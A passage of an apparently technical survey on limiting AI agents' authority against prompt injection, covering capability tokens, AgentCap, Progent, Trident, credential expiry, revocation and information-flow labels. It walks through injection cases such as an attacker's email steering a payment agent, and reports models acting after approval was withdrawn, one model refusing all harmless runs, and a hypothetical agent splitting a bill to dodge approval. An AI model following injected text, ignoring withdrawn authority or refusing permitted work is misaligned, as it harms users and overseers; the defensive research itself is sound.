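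Miller distinguishes references from plain data, which a program has whenever it knows or can work out the value. A token made of text is plain data to a language model that has read it. Deleting the token from the agent's files doesn't remove it from the model's context, and a hijacked agent could paste it into a web form. Subramanian and Sengupta therefore keep keys and signed credentials in a "wallet", a separate program that answers the agent's requests without revealing them.

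Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, are text tokens that a holder can restrict without contacting the issuer. They use a function called HMAC, which computes a short code from a key and a message. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the key. A bank with a secret key K could issue a payment token with the code

code₀ = HMAC(K, token's identifier).

Each new restriction produces a new code, which replaces the old one:

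code₁ = HMAC(code₀, "at most 1,000 euros")

code₂ = HMAC(code₁, "only to the caterer").

When someone presents the token, the bank recomputes the chain from K and enforces all the token's restrictions. A person who received only code₂ can add more restrictions but can't remove "only to the caterer", since that would require code₁. But anyone who kept a copy with code₁ still has the wider token, so the monitor should add the restrictions before the agent receives the token.

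### Signed tokens in AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies many of these ideas to agents that call tools. When the model proposes a call, software outside the model decides whether to issue a signed token for it. A separate gateway checks the token before it lets the call through. Each token applies to one agent, one session, one action and one resource, and has a stated purpose, an expiry time and a maximum number of calls.

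The software issues a token only if all seven of these conditions hold:

- AgentCap has not suspended the agent.
- The tool is in the catalogue.
- Trusted text supports the protected details of the call.
- The stated purpose is on the permitted list.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent already has valid tokens for any steps that must come first.
- The new token would not complete a forbidden combination with others from the same session.

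The sample banking policy shows how this would work in the catering task. A payment token lasts 30 seconds and allows one call, and the agent must first have a token for checking the balance. The recipient is a protected detail. At step 16, the agent requests a token to pay the account in the vendor list, and the software issues it. If the attacker's email hijacks the agent at step 10, the agent can request a token at step 11 and describe the transfer as a bill. The purpose passes the check, because the model supplies it and "pay bill" is on the list of allowed purposes. But the software refuses the token because the attacker's account number appears only in an email.

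The agent now has the payment permission for one step instead of twenty. But its authority still includes every token the software would issue on request, so the protection depends more on the conditions than on the short lifetime. For example, the sample policy doesn't protect the payment amount, so an injection might still cause the agent to overpay the caterer.

An agent can also pass a weaker token to another agent. Write a for the action, r for the resource, b for the number of calls, e for the expiry time and d for how many more times the authority can be passed on. A child token, marked with a prime, is valid only if

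a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d.

Suppose a supervising agent has a token that allows three payments, expires at 10:05 and has a remaining depth of 2. It could give a worker a token that allows one payment, expires at 10:02 and has a depth of 1. The worker could then delegate only once more, because the depth has to fall each time. The gateway checks the signature, the limits and any revocation at each link of the chain, so revoking the supervisor's token also stops the worker.

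The rule can't narrow a token as much as a wrapper can, because the action and the resource have to stay the same. For example, it can't turn a token for payments in general into one for payments to the caterer. It also compares each child only with its own parent, so two workers could each receive permission for all three payments unless the gateway also counts their calls together.

In Subramanian and Sengupta's proposal, a user plans a trip to Paris with a budget of $5,000, and the coordinating agent gives a flight agent $1,500 and permission to reserve seats but not to buy them. When the user accepts the plan, the coordinator revokes the reservation tokens and issues new ones that allow spending. The agents need more authority at the end of the task than at the beginning, and they get it through a new decision by the user rather than by adding permissions to an old token.

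Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another collection of prompt injection attacks.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Change in utility with no attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | −3.9 points |
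| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | −2.0 points |

Some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o asked only for a misleading text answer, which a monitor of tool calls can't stop. In the others, the policy had failed to protect a detail or mark a source as untrusted. Suresh and Gao wrote the policies from AgentDojo's tool and task descriptions and froze them before testing, so a company with less predictable tasks might leave more gaps in its policies. They ran each test once and used no attacks designed to defeat AgentCap.

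A smaller experiment compared AgentCap with simpler limits. In a workflow with three malicious calls, AgentCap blocked all three and still completed the task, while an agent with ambient authority carried out all three. A baseline that limited only the lifetime and number of calls let eight calls through before its allowance ran out. Suresh and Gao don't report how many of the eight were malicious. They object to such limits because an attacker's call within the allowance looks the same as the user's.

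### Policy updates in Progent

AgentCap's developers write its policies by hand. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model write a policy for each task and revise it as the agent gathers more information. An email containing injected instructions could cause this second model to add a permission, so ordinary code checks every revision.

A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a tool depending on the details of the call. The monitor refuses anything that no rule allows. Write A(P) for the set of all calls that policy P allows. A revised policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

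A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the old policy already allowed everything the new one allows. Progent treats any other revision as an expansion, which needs approval.

The sets of allowed calls can be infinite, so Progent can't compare them call by call. Instead, it uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. For each tool, the solver looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. If no such call exists, the revision is a narrowing.

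Suppose the office agent may pay any approved vendor up to 1,000 euros. A revision that allows payments only to the caterer, up to 800 euros, narrows the policy. If the revision instead allows the caterer up to 1,200 euros, it expands the policy even though it removes every other vendor, because the solver can find a payment of 1,100 euros that the old policy did not allow.

The set of allowed calls can therefore only stay the same or shrink between approvals. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. It holds even if an attacker completely controls the model that writes the revisions, but it doesn't guarantee that the original policy was sensible or that a person will refuse a bad expansion.

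Shi and colleagues tested four ways of handling revisions on AgentDojo, where attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence.

| Setting | Narrowings | Expansions | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Updates disabled | None | None | 2.5% |
| Automatic denial | Applied | Refused | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Automatic approval | Applied | Applied | 1.0% |
| Manual approval | Applied | Reviewed by a person, who also reviews the original policy | 0% |

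The headline result of 1.0% comes from a test with automatic approval, which Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. Every expansion took effect, so the subset rule blocked nothing. The figure therefore measures how well GPT-4o writes policies. The rule contributed only the small further drop under automatic denial.

Changing the policy during the run also mattered less than choosing a good one at the start. Attack success fell by 38.9 percentage points, and 37.4 of those came from the original policy, which GPT-4o wrote before the agent read anything untrusted. This may be partly because AgentDojo's tasks are short and often state the goal clearly enough to predict which tools the agent will need.

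Only 6% of revisions were expansions, which suggests that approvals would not be a great burden. However, *Trident* (2026), which presents a competing system, counted an average of 1.06 to 1.62 approval requests per attacked AgentDojo run for Progent, depending on the model. Both figures can be correct if an agent makes many revisions, but more than one request per run suggests a heavier burden than the 6% figure does.

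Estimates of how much Progent reduces task completion also differ. Shi and colleagues found that it maintained utility. When Suresh and Gao ran the released version with GPT-4o, agents completed 68.04% of tasks without an attack and 59.64% under attack. With AgentCap, agents completed 78.35% and 74.88%, and attacks succeeded about as often as with Progent. AgentCap lowered completion without an attack by 3.1 points, so the undefended agent completed about 81% of tasks, and Progent lowered completion by about 13 points in this test. Suresh and Gao attribute Progent's drop to policies that allowed only the details GPT-4o had anticipated.

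*Trident* tested Progent with GPT-4.1 and found a smaller loss, with task completion falling from 82.5% to 76.3% when there was no attack. Under attack, Progent raised utility from 56.9% to 64.0%. Both retests come from developers of competing systems, but they used Progent's published code, and a loss of between 6 and 13 points without an attack seems more plausible than none.

### Narrowing by knowledge and by suspicion

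Progent's main example includes a narrowing that doesn't interfere with the user's task. A user asks the agent to follow a to-do list in an email, which includes posting a summary to the user's own Slack account. The policy at first allows messages to anyone on Slack, because nobody could have listed the right recipient in advance. After the agent looks up the user's account name, "alice", the revised policy allows messages only to alice, the one recipient the task needs.

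This is narrowing by knowledge, in which the monitor removes options because the agent has learned that the task doesn't need them. Narrowing by suspicion removes a permission that the task may still need, because something may have gone wrong with the agent. For example, a fence ends the office agent's payment permission at the first email, while the invoice is still unpaid. AgentCap also narrows by suspicion when it revokes tokens after an agent's trust score falls too far. An agent loses little from narrowing by knowledge if the knowledge is correct, but narrowing by suspicion can stop a legitimate task even when the rule works as intended.

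Progent's subset rule doesn't check whether the information behind a policy revision is true. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a caterer but doesn't name an account, so the original policy allows payments to any account. A forged invoice could lead the model to propose a policy that allows payments only to the attacker's account. Because the new policy allows only a subset of the original payments, it takes effect without approval. The original policy would also have allowed a payment to the attacker, but under the new one the monitor blocks the payment to the real caterer.

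Trident deals with this by controlling where the missing fact may come from. It uses three language models: a planner that chooses actions and never reads untrusted text, a data model that reads the untrusted text and has no tools, and a policy model that writes the task's rules from the user's request before the agent reads any emails. Trident's own example is a caterer's invoice that arrives by email.

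The administrator prepares a template with a blank in it: one payment of at most $5,000 to account θ, provided θ comes from a vendor record on file. The company in the example has three such vendors. Before the run starts, the monitor checks that every way of filling the blank stays within the ceiling for the task, and that this ceiling stays within a fixed company policy. The agent then proceeds as follows:

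1. At the start it can't make any payment, because the blank is empty.
2. The data model reads the email and reports which of the three vendors sent it.
3. The agent looks up that vendor, and the monitor copies the account number from the company's record into the template. The agent can now make one payment to that account.
4. The payment uses up the permission.

The agent's active permissions technically grow at the third step, but the ceiling stays the same, and the general permission to pay a vendor becomes permission to pay this specific vendor. An attacker who controls the email can influence which of the three vendors the agent pays, but can't supply a new account number. The amount has no trusted source in this example, so the template can only limit it.

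Limiting the permission to a single use also protects against some misaligned behaviour. An agent that tried to split the catering bill to avoid needing a manager's approval could make only the first payment, and would have to ask the user before making the second.

Trident also limits how much the email can steer the plan. The data model may give the planner only answers from a fixed set, and the monitor counts each answer against a budget measured in bits. A yes-or-no answer uses 1 bit, and a choice among three vendors uses log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Signals such as "that call failed" count against a separate feedback budget. If the two budgets are β and σ, an attacker can cause at most 2^(β+σ) different sequences of visible agent behaviour, with the models' random choices and the user's decisions held fixed. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof of this bound.

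The bound is loose in practice. On *Trident*'s own benchmark, ReplanInject, the median run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for feedback, depending on the model. Twenty-four bits allow about 16.8 million sequences. The experiments set both budgets too high to stop anything, so the results come from the other parts of the design.

In 43 of ReplanInject's 45 tasks, the agent has to read untrusted content to learn part of what to do. When every approval request was granted, attacks on Trident succeeded in 3.4% to 4.8% of cases across four models. None succeeded when the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. Under attack, Trident completed 54.2% to 74.2% of the tasks and Progent completed 33.9% to 68.7%. When every revision was approved, attacks on Progent succeeded in 7.0% to 41.8% of cases. Progent's policy writer reads the emails, and on these tasks an expansion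 of permissions that the attacker wants can look much like one that the task requires.

With GPT-4.1, Trident cost 3.8 times as much per ReplanInject run as Progent. With the same model and no attack, it completed 68.0% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, while an undefended agent completed 82.5%. The strongest attack designed against Trident succeeded in 10.0% of cases when the user approved everything.

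### Setting permissions once

Progent's original policy performed well, which raises the question of whether permissions need to change during a task at all. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) evaluates a system that sets them once. Each department in a fictional company has a fixed list of permissions its agents can receive. A small language model reads the task description and predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs. The agent receives only the permissions on both lists, minus any that a separate set of rules removes because they would be dangerous in combination.

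Noyan weighted each permission by risk, from 1 to 3, for a total of 31 points. On 100 test tasks, the department lists alone removed 27.9% of these points on average, and adding the predictions raised the average to 84.4%. The combination rules removed no further points because the predicted sets never contained a forbidden pair.

The 84.4% figure counts removing permissions that the task needed as a success, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. In 23% of the tasks, the agent would have lacked at least one necessary permission. Noyan's own standard for use required that rate to be below 10%, together with high precision, and no version of the predictor met the standard. The study compared predictions with labels and had no agent attempt the tasks, so it did not measure utility or attack success.

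A system of this kind would keep the office agent out of databases and code repositories, but the agent would hold the catering task's five permissions for all twenty steps. A fixed set has the advantage that nothing the agent reads later can enlarge it, although Noyan acknowledges that an attacker who can alter the task description could obtain too many permissions at the start.

Noyan tested the combination rules without the predictor, using each department's full list of permissions. One rule removes web requests from an agent that can also read the database, since together they would let it send data out. Such rules blocked 57 legitimate tasks, 56 of which never used both permissions in the pair. Noyan therefore proposes enforcing the rules during the run, so that the agent's permissions shrink as it works. The agent would start with both permissions and lose one only when it used the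 other. In principle this would avoid nearly all the unnecessary blocking, but Noyan has not yet tested it on a working agent.

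## Credentials that end after a time or a number of uses

The simplest way to shrink an agent's authority is expiry, which means granting a permission that ends at a preset limit. The limit can be a time, such as ten minutes, or a number of uses, such as one payment. It usually applies to a credential, the token or key that an agent or its software presents to show that it has a permission. Unlike revocation, expiry doesn't depend on a later decision that has to reach the software that checks the credential.

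Rate limiting is different from both. An agent limited to ten payments an hour can keep going indefinitely and make 1,680 in a week, while an agent limited to ten payments in total has to stop at ten. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) makes the same distinction, that a rate limiter slows a revoked agent but leaves it with its credential, while a use limit ends the credential, so the agent has to request a new one.

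### From tickets and leases to per-task credentials

Kerberos, a login system that MIT developed in the 1980s, gives users tickets that expire after some hours, which limits the value of a stolen one. In 1989, Cary Gray and David Cheriton applied time limits to the local copies of files that computers on a network kept. A server had to avoid changing a file while another computer was relying on an old copy, so they introduced the lease, a promise that a copy will remain valid for a fixed term. To change the file early, the server asks the leaseholders for consent. If one of them has crashed, the server only has to wait for the lease to run out. Short leases reduce this wait but require more renewals, and agent credentials involve the same trade-off.

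Cloud services later replaced many permanent keys with tokens that last for minutes or hours. Just-in-time systems go further, granting a permission only when someone needs it and ending it soon afterwards. For agents, the natural time to grant a permission is at the tool call, which is when Surapani and colleagues want systems to decide what an agent may do.

Many agents still use much cruder credentials, which *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for hardware-protected agent credentials, describes as "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets". A bearer secret works for anyone who has a copy of it. In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock traces the problem to service accounts, which organisations designed for long-lived software such as payroll systems. An agent's task may take minutes, but a copy of its key left in a log file can still work months later.

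Silverlock's design, which the network company Cloudflare published, issues a new credential for each task:

1. Someone writes a template that lists what this kind of task may do.
2. When a task starts, the system takes the overlap between the template and the authority of whoever started the task. This overlap is the task's ceiling.
3. An identity service issues a credential within the ceiling. It expires no later than the task ends.
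4. The software around the model holds a secret key, and the credential works only with proof of that key. A thief who copies the credential alone can't use it.

In Silverlock's example, an agent that checks a company's accounts each night gets ten minutes to fetch a payment processor's report, read two ledgers and post a summary to the finance team. It may also contact the processor's support desk about certain problems. Existing internet standards cover exchanging a broad credential for a narrower one and proving possession of the key. The design as a whole is a reference architecture, and Silverlock reports no measurements of it.

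Expiry also works along a chain of agents. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a design in which every delegated permission has its own lifetime, and an agent's authority is the overlap of the unexpired permissions along its chain. If a supervisor's payment permission ends at 10:05 and its worker's ends at 10:10, the worker can't pay anyone after 10:05. Ding and colleagues describe a related protocol in which a sub-agent depends on a regular "heartbeat" from its parent, and its authority expires within a fixed period when the parent stops.

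### How much a revoked credential can still do

Suppose a service checks whether a credential has expired but doesn't check whether anyone has revoked it. The credential lasts for time T, and the agent makes v calls per unit of time. In the worst case, the owner revokes the credential immediately after issuing it, and the agent continues until it expires:

unauthorised operations ≤ v × T.

If the credential instead allows n uses, then

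unauthorised operations ≤ n.

If a credential allows n requests and an agent has used k of them before the revocation, the agent has only n − k left, however fast it works. Under a time limit, the number left depends on speed. If the credential stays valid for a minute after the revocation, a person who makes one request per second can make 60 more, while an agent that makes 100 per second can make 6,000.

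In Parakhin's simulation, an agent's owner revoked its credential at the start, and the agent then performed 100 operations per tick, the simulation's unit of time.

| How the revocation takes effect | Unauthorised operations |
| --- | --- |
| The credential expires after 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| The agent checks for revocation every 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| The server notifies the agent, which takes 5 ticks | 500 |
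| The credential expires after 50 uses | 50 |

The simulation used no language models or real services. The agent's speed was constant, so all ten runs gave identical results, and the experiment mostly confirms the multiplication. The 120-fold gap between 6,000 and 50 depends on the chosen limits, since a credential that lasted half a tick would have the same bound as one limited to 50 uses.

A second scenario had ten slower agents in a delegation chain at a bank. A time limit allowed 29.9 unauthorised operations on average, and a limit of 60 uses allowed 32.3. Use limits are therefore most helpful for fast agents. A system can also apply both limits, which lowers the bound to the smaller of n and v × T. AgentCap's payment tokens, which expire after 30 seconds or one call, work this way.

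The drawback of a small n is that the agent has to contact the issuer more often. In Parakhin's model, one operation in n requires a renewal, or 2% of operations when n is 50 and 10% when n is 10.

The bound of n applies to each credential separately, so an agent with five credentials of 50 uses each could perform 250 unauthorised operations. It also limits the number of operations but not how harmful they are. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could pick the n most damaging operations, and a single call may be enough to delete a database. Budgets that weight actions by risk are meant to address this.

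### Time and step limits in the catering task

Suppose the office agent's payment permission ends after a fixed number of steps. The agent opens the attacker's email at step 10, could send the attacker 4,000 euros at step 11, and should pay the caterer at step 16.

| Payment permission ends after | Transfer to the attacker at step 11 | Payment to the caterer at step 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step 10 or earlier | Blocked | Blocked |
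| Any of steps 11 to 15 | Allowed | Blocked |
| Step 16 or later | Allowed | Allowed |

Because the attack comes first, any limit that lets the agent pay the caterer also allows the attack. A time limit has the same problem. If every step takes 30 seconds, the agent could make the attacker's transfer after five minutes and should pay the caterer after seven and a half, so a ten-minute credential allows both.

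A limit of one payment works better. The attacker can still get 4,000 euros but can't repeat the transfer. The caterer's payment then fails at step 16, which may alert someone to the problem.

The company could also issue the permission just in time, for one call at step 16. The agent would then not hold it during the fifteen steps before the payment or the four after it. But a hijacked agent can request the permission at step 11, so the protection depends mostly on the issuer's other conditions, as it does with AgentCap's tokens. The short lifetime limits the damage if those conditions fail.

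### Automatic renewal and hijacked agents

A credential that lasts 30 seconds sounds strict. If the issuer renews it whenever the agent asks, though, the agent's authority doesn't shrink at all. The damage bounds above start from the moment of revocation, so they assume that someone has noticed the problem. If a hijack goes unnoticed for time D and renewal is automatic, the agent can make up to

v × (D + T)

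harmful calls. When D is an hour and T is a minute, halving the lifetime reduces this total by less than 1%. Without renewal, the limit is v × T or n from the moment of issue, even if nobody ever notices the hijack.

When credentials renew automatically, detecting misuse faster helps more than shortening their lifetime. *Optional Traps* (2026) tested an alarm that revokes an agent's access when it uses a fake credential planted as bait. In one run, three of a group of attacking agents used the bait 39, 54 and 59 seconds after receiving it. The system cut each one off at its first use and refused their 58 later requests, while the other agents kept their access. In another run, a legitimate agent set off the alarm by choosing the bait even though its instructions contained the correct key.

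Renewal can still be a useful checkpoint if the issuer makes a real decision each time. In Silverlock's design, the issuer checks each renewal request against the task's original ceiling and against any permissions the task has lost since it started. Renewal can't restore those permissions or extend the task's maximum lifetime.

A hijacked agent can pass many such checks because it is the rightful holder of the credential. Binding the credential to a secret key doesn't prevent this, because the software that holds the key will produce the proof for a hijacked agent's requests as it does for any others, unless a monitor blocks them first.

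Expiry therefore protects mainly against theft and forgotten grants. A thief who copies a ten-minute token can use it for at most ten minutes, unless they can renew it. As an example of a forgotten grant, Zhang and colleagues cite Meta's assistant Muse, where an attacker on the user's machine could use capabilities the user had delegated earlier.

A fixed lifetime is also only a guess about how long the agent will need a permission. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents Portico, a monitor for coding agents that ends temporary permissions when a subgoal is complete. In one task, an agent must add a timeout setting to two files. It starts with access to the first file and requests access to the second when it needs it. Once the tests pass, Portico withdraws access to the second file. The agent can't get it back by asking again, because a new grant requires a new event from a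 trusted source, such as a person's approval.

Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a system that gave the same permissions at the same times but never withdrew them. Both were equally successful at the tasks. Portico refused all ten later attempts to reuse an ended permission, while the other system allowed all ten. This small test checks whether the mechanism works, not how often agents misuse old permissions. An agent that an attacker hijacks before the tests pass can still misuse the second file.

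### Expiry halfway through a change

Suppose an agent is moving customer records between two databases and deletes each original after copying it. If its credential expires halfway through, the records will be split between the two databases. Extending the credential until the work is finished would remove the limit just when a hijacked agent might exploit the extra time.

One solution is to make the whole change a single transaction, which the database either completes or cancels. Another is to check before the first deletion that enough time or uses remain. For longer jobs, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga in 1987. A saga is a series of short transactions, each paired with a second transaction that compensates for it. If the job stops early, the system runs the compensating transactions for the steps it has completed.

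*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) treats compensation as a separate task that needs its own authority. Revoking a permission doesn't start it automatically. In the database example, the agent could lose its permission to delete originals while a trusted program keeps permission to copy records back. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't really be undone, so a saga should leave them until last.

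A permission with a very short lifetime can expire before even a single write. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) ran sixteen workers in one program on a desktop computer, each writing to a different record. When permissions lasted 100 milliseconds, almost none of 1,600 writes succeeded, because the typical delay between issue and use was 342 milliseconds. When they lasted one second, about 99% succeeded. When the workers ran as separate programs on a cloud server, the delay fell to about 21 milliseconds and 95.5% of writes succeeded within the 100-millisecond limit. The right lifetime therefore depends on how the system performs under load. The tests covered only single writes, which the service either applied in full or refused, so expiry never left one half-finished.

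### Work that continues after its credential ends

Suppose the office agent schedules the caterer's payment for Friday and its payment permission expires on Wednesday. The bank will still pay on Friday, because it accepted the instruction while the permission was valid. Zhu and Wang examine this problem for agents that leave behind queued jobs, sub-agents and scheduled tasks. They argue that the usual ways of stopping an agent establish less than they seem to:

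| Action | What it establishes | What may still happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancelling the task | A service accepted or attempted the cancellation | Sub-agents and queued jobs finish their work |
| Stopping the agent's program | That program has ended | Remote tasks and scheduled jobs continue |
| Revoking the agent's token | The issuer no longer treats that token as valid | Other tokens derived from it, and jobs already accepted, still take effect |

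Stopping everything the agent started can also be a mistake. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, two grants, A and B, support the same remote worker. Shutting down the worker when A ends would interrupt legitimate work under B, but leaving it running might let it finish a job that only A authorised.

Their goal is "root-scoped quiescence", where the root is the original grant. A grant is quiescent when nothing that began under it can cause a new protected change. Reaching that state takes four steps:

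1. A central ledger retires the grant, so nobody can issue new tokens or create new sub-tasks under it.
2. Every service that can make a protected change puts up a barrier. From then on, it refuses any change that relies on the retired grant.
3. The services account for all the work that was still open. They close each job, record that it took effect before the barrier, or move it to another valid grant that covers exactly the same work.
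4. A verifier checks that every service has reported and that every message sent between services has a recorded outcome. Only then does it certify that the grant is quiescent.

The verifier returns "not quiescent" if it finds a live job and "indeterminate" if information is missing, however long it has waited. A service that can't report its open jobs or block late ones therefore prevents certification.

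Zhu and Wang tested the approach with local programs that stood in for remote services. After a cancellation alone, an already scheduled job still took effect in both cases they tried. Retiring the grant without a barrier also let the job through in the one case they tried. With the barrier, the service rejected the late job in both cases, and again after a restart. These tests are too small to show how the protocol would perform across real companies' services, but they do show that the decisive check has to take place where the change happens. For the office agent, the bank would have to check on Friday whether the payment was still authorized.

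### Checking authority when a change takes effect

An agent often acts some time after reading the approval for an action, and someone may withdraw the approval in between. The service that makes the change should therefore check, in the same indivisible operation as the change, that a current approval covers exactly that change and that the facts it was based on are still true. Santos-Grueiro calls this commit-time authorization.

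A single approval has to satisfy all these conditions. Suppose a manager approves a catering bill of 800 euros and the caterer then raises it to 950. The manager approves the new amount but later withdraws that second approval. A system that checks each condition separately could find that the first approval is still in force and that the second matches the current amount, then let the payment through even though no approval still in force covers 950 euros.

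Santos-Grueiro tested models on 54 synthetic tasks, each in an unchanged version and four versions in which something might have invalidated the approval. The model saw the result of an authorization check and chose whether to go ahead. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, reached the visible goal in 262 of 270 runs, but only 55 of those completions were authorized. In the other 207, it went ahead despite an explicit warning.

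That result is weak evidence about stronger models. The other four models rarely ignored the warning, though some were too cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in 4 of 215 runs with a warning but also refused all 54 harmless runs.

A second experiment is more informative about agents at work. The models carried out 18 service tasks, such as updating a ticket, under instructions that allowed an action only while its approval and conditions still held. Partway through, the researcher withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. Each model did 36 such runs with no signal, 36 with a notice of the change, and 36 with a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often a model completed the task without valid authority.

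| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The totals for Claude Fable 5 are lower because its provider refused some of the requests. Without a signal, the agents often couldn't have known about the change, so these failures don't necessarily reflect bad judgement. Still, most models missed more than half of the changes they could have found with their ordinary reading tools. The status tool helped only if the model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 12.

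Ordinary measures of utility can miss when an agent acts after its permission has been withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench and withdrew it just before the agent's first change. Four of the models went ahead anyway in all twelve of their runs, and the benchmark's scorer gave every run full marks.

A permission check by the service works even if the model doesn't notice that its permission has ended. In a coding experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models fixed software bugs and tried to publish the fixes after losing permission to publish. A service that checked only the state of the code published all twelve fixes, while one that also checked the permission published none to the live version. In eleven of the twelve runs with the permission check, the agent instead published to a test version for which it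 had separate approval, as its instructions suggested.

Expiry matters again when one service handles approvals and another makes the changes. For example, a bank making a payment can't freeze a company's approval system. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service issues a reservation for one exact change, and the other service uses up the reservation as it makes that change. The reservation stays valid until it expires, even if someone withdraws the original approval in the meantime. Any lease carries this risk, but here it is limited to one known change.

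## Losing permissions after reading untrusted content

A ten-minute credential expires after ten minutes whether the agent reads the company's own vendor list or emails from strangers. Other designs remove permissions depending on what the agent has read. These designs follow a rule that a security researcher proposed for ordinary programs in 1977, and they share its drawbacks.

### Biba's low-water-mark rule

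Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation designed a scheme to stop unreliable data from corrupting important data. It gives every program and file an integrity level, which represents how far it can be trusted. Under the low-water-mark rule, a program may read anything, but if it reads something with a lower level than its own, its level drops to match. It may change a file only if its level is at least as high as the file's.

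Write i(s) for the program's level and i(o) for the level of what it reads. After the reading,

new i(s) = min(i(s), i(o)).

Suppose company files have level 2, outside email has level 1, and making a payment requires level 2. The office agent starts at level 2 and stays there while it reads the vendor list. It drops to level 1 when it reads the first email, in step 4, so it can't pay the caterer at step 16. Rereading the vendor list wouldn't restore level 2, because the agent's level is the lowest level of anything it has read so far.

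For the same reason, everything tends to end up at the lowest level. Lecture slides from Purdue University describe a variant in which files drop too. If a program at a low level changes a file, the file drops to that program's level, and so does anything that reads it later.

Around 2000, a project called LOMAC brought the low-water-mark rule to Linux in a form that ordinary users were meant to barely notice. Unix users often chain small programs with pipes, which pass one program's output to the next. Tim writes in *LWM*, a September 2000 post to a FreeBSD mailing list, that low-integrity data sent through a pipe lowers the integrity level of the program that reads it. If the first program in a chain opens a downloaded file, every program in the chain can be lowered. Exempting pipes would have left a large security hole because they are so widely used.

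A program that loses privileges because of what it reads may also fail in ways its developers didn't plan for. For example, a text editor that opens an important file and then a downloaded one might no longer be able to save the first. Researchers at Stony Brook University call this self-revocation. They still consider taking privileges away after a read more usable than Biba's strict policy, which forbids programs from reading less trusted data and requires someone to choose each program's trust level in advance.

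Agents have one advantage over Unix programs here, which is that the software running them can start a new context for each task. An agent that dropped to the lowest permission level yesterday can therefore start today at the highest, provided it doesn't load yesterday's notes.

### How labels spread through an agent

FIDES, a Microsoft system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present, applies a version of the rule to agents. It attaches a label to everything the agent handles. One part of the label says whether the data is trusted or untrusted, and the other says whether it is public or secret. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔, which takes the more restrictive value for each part:

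(trusted, secret) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, secret).

The labels can also list people. If Ann, Bob and Cat may read one document and Bob, Cat and Dan may read another, only Bob and Cat may read a text based on both. An integrity label lists everyone who could have written the data, so the label on the combined text would list every possible writer of either document.

In the simplest version of the design, labels spread through the agent loop like this:

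1. A tool returns a result with a label.
2. The software adds the result to the conversation history and joins its label to the history's label.
3. The model reads the history and proposes a tool call, which receives the history's label.
4. The monitor checks that label. A consequential call, such as a payment, goes through only if it is trusted.

The office agent's history is trusted until the first email arrives at step 4. Every call the model proposes after that is untrusted, including the payment at step 16. With two levels of trust, joining labels gives the same result as the low-water-mark rule.

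The software distrusts a payment made after the agent reads eleven unrelated emails because it can't rule out that one of them influenced the call. In an ordinary program, an analyst can trace which variables went into a result. But a language model can paraphrase an email beyond recognition, or follow an instruction in it without repeating a word. Giving the output the label of the whole context is safe, though Costa and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too cautious.

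The full version of FIDES reduces the problem by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's context. If a result would make the history's label more restrictive, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Suppose a user asks the agent to forward the three latest emails to a colleague on Slack. The model can pass the variable's name to the messaging tool without reading the emails, so the decision to send remains trusted even though the message contains untrusted text.

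If the user wants a summary, a separate model with no tools can read the emails, as in Trident, and store the summary in another variable. This model can also answer the main model in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A policy might accept that answer in a trusted decision while refusing free text from the same source. Using GPT-4o and enforcing its policies, FIDES completed 8% more AgentDojo tasks on average than a basic planner.

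Labels of this kind don't stop every leak. If an agent contacts a supplier only when a secret bank balance is high enough, anyone who sees the message learns something about the balance, even if the message contains only public text. FIDES controls the data that goes into a call but not what an observer can infer from the fact that the agent made it.

### Relative security

A fence is a coarser version of the same policy. It gives the agent's whole context one label and revokes a fixed set of tools as soon as untrusted content arrives. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves that this protects an agent's private data under certain conditions.

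The proof uses a standard called relative security, which compares the real agent with an imaginary one called the reference. The reference has the same plan and monitor, but its model never obeys instructions in untrusted content. An attacker has found a leak if they can tell two possible values of the user's private data apart. The real agent is relatively secure if, for every leak, the attacker could also have told those two values apart by dealing with the reference, perhaps by sending it a different email.

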